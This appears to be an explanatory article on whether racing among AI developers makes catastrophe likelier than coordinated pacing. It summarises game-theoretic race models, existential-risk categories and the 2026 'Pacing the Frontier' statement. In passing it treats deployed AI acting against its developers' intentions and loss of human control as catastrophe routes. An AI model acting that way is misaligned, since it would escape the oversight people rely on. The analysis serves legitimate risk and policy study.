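# Does competitive, unplanned technological development make catastrophe likelier than deliberate steering?

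## The question, the arrangements compared and the outcomes feared

When rival companies or states develop a powerful technology, usually nobody chooses its overall pace or direction. People asked whether this makes disaster likelier than deliberate collective choice would, first about nuclear weapons and later about biotechnology and nanotechnology. The question became unusually concrete for artificial intelligence on 28 July 2026, when employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), calling for the means to slow all of their employers down together.

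The statement starts from the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, so that AI systems would do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories write that it is hard to predict how much this would speed up development, but that capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option to take more time. But each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. The statement's only request is that the US government support international work on technical and political tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The signatories want the ability to slow down but leave open whether anyone should use it.

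The list grew to 1,386 names, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the statement as companies. So many signatures from insiders are good evidence that the competitive pressure is real, but much weaker evidence that slowing down would make anyone safer, since nobody has yet tried it with AI. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Another, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed that the problem is real, but added that the work must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Sutskever thus adds an important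 comparison between good and bad coordination to Gao's comparison between a race and coordination.

### What the claim says

Competitive development is development by rival firms or states in which no one sets the overall pace or direction. Steering is deliberate collective choice of which technologies people develop, in what order, how fast and under what safeguards. The claim is that a bad outcome is more probable under competition:

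P(bad outcome | competitive development) > P(bad outcome | steering)

The bad outcome can take three forms. A catastrophe is a sudden disaster that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control over the future. A dystopia is a world that survives but has permanently lost most of what makes life worth living. Stagnation is a permanent halt far below what civilisation could have reached.

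The claim is only that catastrophe is likelier under competition than under steering. It is true if the risk is 2% under competition and 1% under steering, and false if the risks are 30% and 40%. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous can therefore reject the claim, and an optimist about AI can accept it. Catastrophe can also take several forms. A steering scheme might make war less likely but tyranny more likely, in which case evidence about war alone would not settle the comparison.

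### Unplanned, competitive and fast

Critics of technological races tend to group together the objections that nobody is in charge, that rivals are trying to beat each other and that everything is moving too quickly. These conditions often occur together, but they can also occur separately.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes a case close to that of a single inventor or laboratory working in no particular hurry. Australian researchers modified the mousepox virus to make a contraceptive virus for controlling pest mice, and accidentally produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. Scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the researchers quickly published the work in the open literature. Nothing in Bostrom's account depends on a rival or a deadline. Steering could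 still have mattered if someone had reviewed the experiment beforehand or the decision to publish.

The Manhattan Project, the American crash programme that built the first atomic bombs, is nearly the reverse. A government chose the goal, the budget and the order of work, which is about as much planning as any technology has had. The project also moved very fast, and its physicists worried for a time that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed this to be impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to judge a risk by what they know at the time. The philosopher Toby Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that great-power war formed the background to the bomb's development. The United States planned its own programme within a contest that nobody planned. A national AI project that sets out to beat another country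 would likewise be competitive development, however well organised, because steering requires a choice that covers all the developers whose rivalry sets the pace.

A regulated market combines competition with collective limits. Drug companies compete hard for patents and sales, but none may sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the results of its trials. The pace of development depends a good deal on how demanding the regulator is.

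The distinction matters because each diagnosis would call for a different remedy. If rivalry does the damage, one developer moving at the same speed would be safer than five. If speed does it, five developers under a speed limit might be acceptable. If the trouble is that nobody looks ahead, even a slow monopoly needs somebody to review its work. In AI, the three problems are connected because developers are in a race, meaning that they compete and the first to arrive gets an extra reward. Rivalry makes them move faster, which leaves less time to look ahead.

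### From open rivalry to a halt

There are also several arrangements between unrestricted competition and a complete halt in development. They differ in who sets the pace and how much competition remains.

| Arrangement | Who sets the overall pace | What happens to rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Open rivalry | No one | It continues, limited mainly by money and hardware |
| Voluntary pacing | Each developer, for itself | It continues, and a developer that slows may lose ground |
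| Common rule | An authority or agreement that binds every developer | It continues within the limit |
| One joint project | Whoever governs the project | It ends among members and may continue with outsiders |
| Singleton | The single highest decision-maker | It continues only where the singleton permits it |
| Halt | Whoever can enforce the stop | Open development ends, but the temptation to cheat remains |

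In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) places the world of June 2026 in the first row. He describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and says neither is meaningfully regulated.

Pacing means slowing the development of capabilities, without stopping it for good, so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Developers can do this voluntarily. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, commented under the July statement that he would like AI companies to start designing coordination mechanisms even before the government is involved. The difficulty, as the statement notes, is that anyone who slows down alone bears the whole burden of doing so.

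A common rule spreads that burden by limiting speed or risk for every developer at once. It can be more targeted than a speed limit. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would require developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and to safety research, and to stay below a monthly ceiling on risk. Companies could still compete on everything else.

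In a joint project, the rivals stop competing and build together. Economic models do not quite support the idea that fewer competitors always means less danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing towards artificial general intelligence. In this model, consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, as can limits on resources, devices that let firms commit themselves, and the cautious entry of a public developer, but no single arrangement is best in all environments.

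The most centralised possibility is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent threats to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The term covers more than world governments. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, but so would a superintelligent machine (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task) or a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers reward one another for following it. A singleton might contain a great variety of independent groups, much as a liberal state does. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, including arms races, but it would also make the whole of civilisation dependent on one decision-maker.

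A halt differs from the other entries because it is defined by the speed of development (zero), not by who imposes it. In practice, it requires a common rule or a singleton to enforce it. Voluntary restraint could in principle produce a halt, but only for as long as every capable developer took part.

### Steering on paper and in practice

Under ideal steering, those in charge have good information and good motives, and everyone complies. Gan's model roughly illustrates this with a regulator who decides how one AI company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The regulator aims only to minimise the probability of catastrophe, subject to a cap on the services that customers lose and a twelve-month limit on any delay. In a scenario where full-speed development ends in catastrophe with 75% probability, moving computing power from customers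 to safety research, much of it early, lowers that probability to 51%. In a milder scenario, it falls from 25% to 14%. Gan says these figures follow from assumed judgements about risk and are not estimates of the real danger.

They do illustrate how much good steering could achieve if the assumptions held. A real regulator would have a harder time. Gan notes that distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder than detecting computing power, and that honest safety research can also advance capabilities. This model also uses a twelve-month deadline in place of a live rival, whereas an actual rival might refuse to join, or join and cheat.

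Motives and judgement can fail as well. Ord wants much stronger institutions for managing existential risks, and in the interview with Fitch he accepts that humanity cannot learn about existential disasters by trial and error, because the first one would be the last. But he concedes that institutions which take this to heart may overreach in trying to protect humanity, and diminish its potential in a different way without anyone recognising it.

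Whether competitive development is riskier than steering depends partly on how likely steering is to be done well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that competitive development carries a 20% risk of a bad outcome and steering done well carries 10%. Steering done badly carries 40%, perhaps because it concentrates power or drives dangerous work into secret programmes. Competition is then riskier than steering done well. But if an actual attempt at steering has an even chance of going well, its overall risk is half of 10% plus half of 40%, or 25%, which is higher than the risk from competition. With these numbers, the attempt reduces risk only if its chance of going well is better than two in three.

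A person can consistently believe that a wise world would steer AI and that the governments we have should not try, or should try only the more modest arrangements. Much apparent disagreement about whether competition is dangerous may really be about how likely steering is to go well. Competition should be assessed just as realistically. Actual rivals are subject to laws, worry about their reputations and employ people who object in open letters, so assuming that they are perfectly reckless would exaggerate the advantages of steering, just as assuming a perfect regulator does.

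### The outcomes

Bostrom's 2002 paper defines an existential risk as one where the adverse outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorts such outcomes into four classes.

A *bang* is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate. Bostrom says one could result from an arms race between two states with advanced nanotechnology, in which each has a strong incentive to build up its weapons and, in a crisis, to strike first. He remarks that people also predicted the nuclear arms race, and it happened anyway.

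In a *crunch*, human life goes on but never develops much further. For instance, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might come to dominate the world and use surveillance to make its government impossible to overthrow. Bostrom also includes less dramatic crunches, in which a civilisation collapses and cannot rebuild, or finds the next technological steps too hard.

In a *shriek*, civilisation becomes far more advanced but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. This could happen if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation gradually loses the things people value, because evolution favours whoever spends everything on competing. Bostrom's example is a race to colonise space, which would be won by those who put all their resources into sending out more colonisers.

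Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* replaced these names with plainer ones: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. The last three are defined in terms of technological maturity, roughly the point at which a civilisation has close to the most control over nature it could ever have. Stagnation means never reaching it, flawed realisation means reaching it in a bad form that cannot be fixed, and subsequent ruination means reaching it in good shape and then losing everything. Catastrophe, as defined above, is somewhat broader than a bang because it includes sudden disasters that leave survivors.

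Ord's classification is most useful for dystopias. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world whose civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse, distinguishes such a world from a bad century that people could recover from. Ord then sorts these dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each type.

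A dystopia is *undesired* if nobody wants it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and all must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but none can safely be the first to stop. Overuse of a shared resource is a milder example of the same problem, since each user gains by taking more, whatever the others do.

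An *enforced* dystopia suits some of its inhabitants and is imposed on the rest, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a local example. In a *desired* dystopia, most inhabitants approve of their world, but it lacks something essential. Bostrom's example is a thriving economy in which machines or digital minds do all the work and none of them is conscious, so no one is left for whom life could go well or badly. As the EA Forum article points out, whether a world counts as a dystopia depends partly on moral theory. A classical utilitarian might count a permanent version of today's most comfortable societies as one, because so much attainable happiness would never exist.

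Open rivalry leads most naturally to arms races and the bangs that may follow. It also leads naturally to the undesired dystopia and the whimper, since both arise when individual incentives add up to something nobody chose. Stagnation is a more natural result of a halt or a singleton. Until now, other countries would overtake a country whose policies stopped its growth, and they might then invade it or force it to reform. Bostrom observes in *The Future of Humanity* that a singleton would have no outside competitor to do this.

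The enforced dystopia is harder to assign to one arrangement. It requires concentrated power, which seems to count against steering, but a race can also concentrate power if the winner gains a technological lead that nobody can challenge. Bostrom mentions this possibility in his paper on singletons and suggests that a singleton created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. A race may therefore produce the kind of world that its defenders hope competition will prevent. Desired dystopias could also arise under either arrangement. Competition might make it profitable to replace conscious workers, and a contented majority might vote to replace them. The main difference is that dissenters could leave for another society if there were rival ones.

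These routes have no probabilities attached, and a common route is not necessarily a likely one. Bostrom thought in 2002 that a crunch was much less probable than a bang, but he added that crunches would need a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially, which several forms of steering would cause.

### How risk depends on time

Arrangements that change the pace of development also change how long people are exposed to its dangers. Economists compare them using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a month. The chance of avoiding disaster for a year is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11%. This is slightly less than 12% because the risk in each later month matters only if the world has survived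 the earlier ones.

Some risks persist for as long as a condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls these state risks and gives asteroids as an example. If asteroids can't be deflected, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from the move to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The usual example is the creation of the first superintelligence. The distinction appears to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

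Delaying superintelligence involves a trade-off. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that a later arrival gives researchers more time to work on alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend), which could reduce the step risk. Meanwhile, every other danger keeps accumulating. Bostrom considered the trade-off favourable because he judged the state risks of waiting to be low relative to the step risk from AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a summary from a reading group on his book.

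Gan complicates this picture with a model in which AI carries both step risk and state risk. The step risk comes from training a more capable system, which is dangerous however slowly the developer does it. The state risk comes from a system already in use, which can be misused or act against its developers' intentions in every month of use. Slower research spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces the danger, and delay helps only to the extent that somebody uses the time to build that knowledge. In this model, slowing down without doing safety research would increase the total risk.

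A complete halt faces a similar objection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that once any risky technology exists, standing still is not safe either, because further development can bring technical solutions sooner and make societies rich enough to spend more on safety. In their model, the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is an argument against stopping everything, but a weaker one against steering in general. Gan points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as varying only in speed, whereas steering can also change its direction by holding back dangerous lines of research while protective ones go ahead.

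## How a contest to be first raises the chance of disaster

Rival developers may not choose the speed that minimises total risk, because each may accept extra danger to improve its chance of coming first. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice in several ways. Their models help to show which features of a race make it dangerous and which remedies would work if the assumptions held, but the resulting probabilities are not forecasts.

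### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions hold a team back, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

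How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity e towards its rivals. If a rival builds a successful AI, the team gets a utility of 1 − e. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without losing the race, so it needs to know when the follower would find it worthwhile to overtake.

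If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake only by dropping to a safety level just below s − Δ, because it has to make up for its lower capability. Its expected payoff from winning this way is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff from losing is therefore s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

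s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety level is therefore the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, and this matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give. It is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team gains by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. At enmity 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero. The teams' skills are the same in all three cases, so the risk changes only because of how badly each team wants to stop the other from winning.

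To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range that starts at zero. A wide range means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With capabilities between 0 and 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
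| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the formulas give a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

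The more surprising finding is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to give up precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help. But this result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* drops that assumption and finds that rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete harder if they are close and less if they are far apart. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. I would therefore not treat the original result as a general argument for secrecy.

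This model assumes that the only drawback of precautions is that they can make a team lose the race, so a team with no rivals would take every precaution, and all the danger comes from competition. The model therefore can't establish that a lone developer would be safe, but it does show how the size of the lead, enmity between teams and the number of teams affect the danger once a race is under way.

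### A race measured in months

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes one choice about safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead models three AI companies, or labs, over time and lets them choose how fast to go. The race spans what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

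At full speed, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Each lab's total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the lab decides. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the pace of progress. Better AI also speeds up the research, so by the end of the takeoff period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the beginning.

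At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, but the second half of the capability gains arrives in roughly the last three. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those final months. If a lab halves its research share to 25%, it still finishes in 22.1 months, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that protects all later systems. At the 5% share, a year of it cuts the hazard rate at any later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. The hazard rate at each moment is

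hazard rate = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

with state risk measured per month and step risk per unit of capability gained. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A total of about 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75%.

At the full-speed research share, an extra month of delay lowers this total by about 0.108 through added safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through added state risk. The net reduction, which Gan calls the value of a month, is about 0.083, or 8.3%. If all three labs took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to roughly 73%.

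### When a lab would wait another month

If the world survives, each lab keeps the value of its own business and has a chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. The prize makes up half of the industry's total value. A lab that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning it, compared with one third if all three arrive together.

Suppose one lab considers waiting another month while its rivals carry on. Waiting would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25% because later profits are worth slightly less than earlier ones, and by another 2.5% because it would be less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. Waiting would also make the world a little safer, but the lab's own systems produce only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay would reduce the danger by only a third as much as a delay by everyone. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if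 a month's delay by everyone is worth at least three times 2.75%, or 8.25%. Gan calls this threshold the lab's hurdle and rounds it to 8.3%.

A common rule delays all three labs together. Nobody's odds change, since one of them will win the prize anyway, and the industry receives the whole reduction in danger. The only remaining cost is the 0.25% from later profits. The labs would therefore agree to keep slowing down until another month of delay saved less than 0.25%. For N labs, the two hurdles are

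racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

common-rule hurdle = r

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 7.5% a month and π of one half, the racing hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or 8.25%.

Given these hurdles, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe, while labs under the common rule take 69 months with a 6% probability. The rule cuts the share of computing power used for capability research to 0.06%, which is close to a pause at first, but growth in computing power eventually lets the labs finish.

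A country with a serious foreign rival could hardly spend more than four extra years on this. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), limits the delay to about 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need around a year to catch up if the leader halted. With that limit, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe. That figure is a better guide to what a domestic rule could achieve in the scenario than the 6% left by the unlimited rule. The limited rule removes 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 for the unlimited rule.

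### The prize and the hazard externality

Labs in this model race partly for the prize and partly because of the hazard externality, the share of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. Gan removes each of these causes, and the table shows the hurdle and the probability of catastrophe in each case.

| | Each lab counts a third of the danger it adds | Each lab counts all the danger it adds |
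|---|---|---|
| Arriving early helps to win the prize | 8.25% hurdle, 75% risk | 2.75% hurdle, 33% risk |
| Arriving early does not help | 0.75% hurdle, 12% risk | 0.25% hurdle, 6% risk |

Risk is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule, and the share explained by the reward for arriving early depends on which change comes first. Removing the reward first cuts risk from 75% to 12%, so the reward seems to explain 63 of the 69 points, or 91%. If the labs first start counting all the danger they add, risk falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the reward afterwards accounts for only the last 27 points, or 39%. The reward's average share over the two orders is 65%.

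The order in which the causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger needs three times as much benefit from delay before it will wait, whatever its reasons for hurrying. Its private gain from saving a month is 2.75%, and three times that is 8.25%. Either cause alone produces a much slower race than both together. So even within the model, it would be misleading to say that commercial rivalry causes 91% of the danger without saying which cause was removed first.

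### One careful lab, safer labs and open research

Since both causes involve how labs affect one another, a single lab can't do much about them alone. If one lab cuts its research share to the common-rule level of 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as if the limit bound all three labs. A more moderate cut by one lab achieves about the same fraction of the reduction possible if all three made it. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

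Rivals don't always slow down when one lab shows restraint. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes them slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of each lab's existing business, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain that in their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. A promise that the firm could quietly abandon would give its rivals no reason to change course.

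Requiring more safety work lowers risk in Gan's model, but the labs partly undo the benefit by speeding up. If every lab must devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, speeding up becomes less dangerous, so the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. Risk still falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, to lower risk without slowing the race.

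Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced 25% more knowledge, risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but the labs would speed up enough to bring it back up to 66%. Safety research and safety requirements still lower risk in the model, so it gives no reason to oppose them, but they lower it less when nothing limits speed.

If every lab published its capability findings immediately, both causes of racing would disappear. All the labs would always be at the same level, so speed would no longer help any of them win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance everyone's systems together, so in deciding how much to do, the lab would weigh all the extra danger against its own gain from finishing sooner. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

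Actual open-source releases fall well short of full publication. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start in the meantime, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to speed that research up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can use published findings, and people who might misuse them. Full publication is useful here mainly for checking the mechanism, because it shows that labs stop racing once they can't get ahead.

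### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% risk at full speed is an input to the model, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chooses the other settings to reproduce it. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 points to 21. The prize also explains less of the gap, averaging 44% (69% if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second).

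The calibration fails if the risk from a full-speed takeoff is below about 11.8%. Discounting and the hazard externality alone would then push labs past a 50% research share, leaving none of that share to attribute to the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should probably be lower than the model's input. Even so, someone who thinks that a full-speed takeoff carries a 10% risk can't use these results to argue that the prize is the main problem.

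The benefit of delay depends on how quickly safety knowledge grows, and Gan writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. The race model makes a fairly favorable assumption, that half of the normal growth in safety knowledge needs no dedicated computing power, so some protection comes with time alone. If safety knowledge did not grow at all, delay would only do harm, and not even a common rule would slow the labs down. Delay also adds risk if systems are equally dangerous at every level of capability and training new ones carries no danger.

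Other conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Suppose that slowing down reduces risk, and that each month of delay reduces it more when labs are moving faster. Then, whatever numbers are used, a lab that keeps all the gains from its own speed but counts only a third of the danger will go faster than the three labs would choose to go together. The calculations help estimate the size of this difference, but they can't be independent evidence that it exists.

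The strength of the prize also depends partly on how Gan calibrates the model. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then works out how much a head start must be worth to make them do so. Discounting and the hazard externality account for 0.75 percentage points of the 8.25% hurdle, and the prize has to account for the rest. The 50% share may be too low for some companies. Gan reports elsewhere that, according to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, though not all of that need be capability research.

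If a head start were half as valuable as Gan assumes, the labs would put only 8% of their computing power into research. They would take 29 months and face a 49% risk, which is about what the common rule achieves with a 12-month limit. Evidence on how much AI companies actually gain by being a few months ahead would therefore help a great deal in judging how dangerous their race is. An early lead may be worth little in the long run if customers readily switch to whichever model is best, but far more if the leader can use its AI to build the next one faster.

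The model also favours the common rule by assuming that every lab obeys it and that enforcing it takes no resources. Under a real rule, labs would have a reason to cheat, because a secret advance would still improve their odds of winning. The only catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, and all danger ends with the takeoff period, so slow labs face no added risk from other threats that build up in the meantime.

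On the other hand, the racing labs in Gan's model have less freedom than real ones. Each picks a single research share and keeps it throughout, so no lab can slow down on the condition that others do the same. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study firms that can adjust their pace over time, and such firms may restrain themselves without a common rule. Gan thus compares a fairly rigid form of competition with a form of steering in which labs are unusually obedient, and both choices widen the gap between the two.

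### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Gan's main version of the model, every additional lab makes the race more intense. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% risk. Four labs put in 95%, the most they can, and the risk reaches 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed.

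In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Polborn, who also co-wrote the paper with Bueno de Mesquita, finds nearly the opposite. In this model, developers choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful and improve the developer's chance of winning, but if any developer passes an unknown danger point, everyone suffers the catastrophe.

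In this model, the most reckless developer determines the danger for everyone. A more careful developer reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions until it is just as reckless. In equilibrium, all developers are equally reckless, and how reckless they are depends only on how much the developer that most values winning wants to win. Polborn mentions Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending humanity. Caution like Compton's would not lower the danger in the model if a rival wanted to win badly enough.

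The risk of catastrophe is highest with two developers, provided that none values winning more than it fears catastrophe. In Polborn's example, danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. Suppose developers value winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and a small technical advantage greatly improves the chance of winning (π = 0.1 and α = 30). Polborn's formula then gives a 42% risk with two developers and 32% with five. If a technical advantage matters much less (α = 3), the risks fall to 6.7% and 4.5%. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Another equilibrium always exists, in which every developer abandons restrictions because the others have.

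The models differ on the effect of adding competitors because they make different assumptions about how danger adds up. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond its rivals bears the full loss if it triggers a catastrophe, however many others would die too. Each extra rival also makes it less likely that a small advantage will win the contest, so there is less to gain from recklessness. The main version of Gan's model divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, and each lab takes a smaller share into account as the number of labs grows.

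When Gan instead gives every lab a fixed amount of danger, the reward for speed peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs could cause a disaster. Whether two companies would become safer by merging therefore depends partly on how their risks combine. A merger removes a possible source of disaster if each company adds its own separate risk, but if one reckless company can destroy everyone, it may matter little whether there are two others or ten.

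The models agree much more closely about the effect of making an early lead more decisive. Danger rises in Polborn's model when technical superiority counts for more, in Gan's when a head start is more valuable, and usually in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* when players can win by a small margin. This suggests that reducing the reward for coming first could make a race safer even if the number of competitors stayed the same. Sharing the benefits of advanced AI among rivals might help, as might making it easier for a company in second place to catch up.

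Fear of catastrophe does not reliably stop a race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms keep racing when their number exceeds a critical level, even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, explained to UChicago Harris that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise argues that waiting gives a developer no protection if ruin is equally likely whoever gets there first.

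The critical number of firms also affects whether limits on computing power would help. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence closer. With few firms, it can also make the result safer, because they can put more into both safety and speed, but in a crowded market it increases the danger. Dziuda therefore suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, which would be the wrong approach if the risk came mainly from rivalry between the last two.

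## When rivals restrain themselves without a common rule

Real rivals, unlike the labs in Gan's model, can watch each other and change course, and they may want the prize less once they take the danger seriously. Companies or countries may therefore hold back out of self-interest alone, without any authority making them.

### Three games with the same two moves

In the simplest models, each of two rivals chooses between racing and holding back. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) applies them to the decision to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. A company that starts gains a benefit of 1, but its project does expected damage r to both companies.

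Suppose that the damage from two projects adds up and that r is 0.75. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.25 |
| A races | 0.25, −0.75 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get −0.5, although both could have had 0. A promise to hold back would do little good unless somebody could enforce it, since each company would gain by breaking it. With these payoffs, the dilemma exists only when the danger, r, is between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, both companies are better off racing than holding back, and above it, neither wants to race even alone.

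A second project might add no danger, for example if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case, if r is 1.5, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −1.5, −0.5 |
| A races | −0.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

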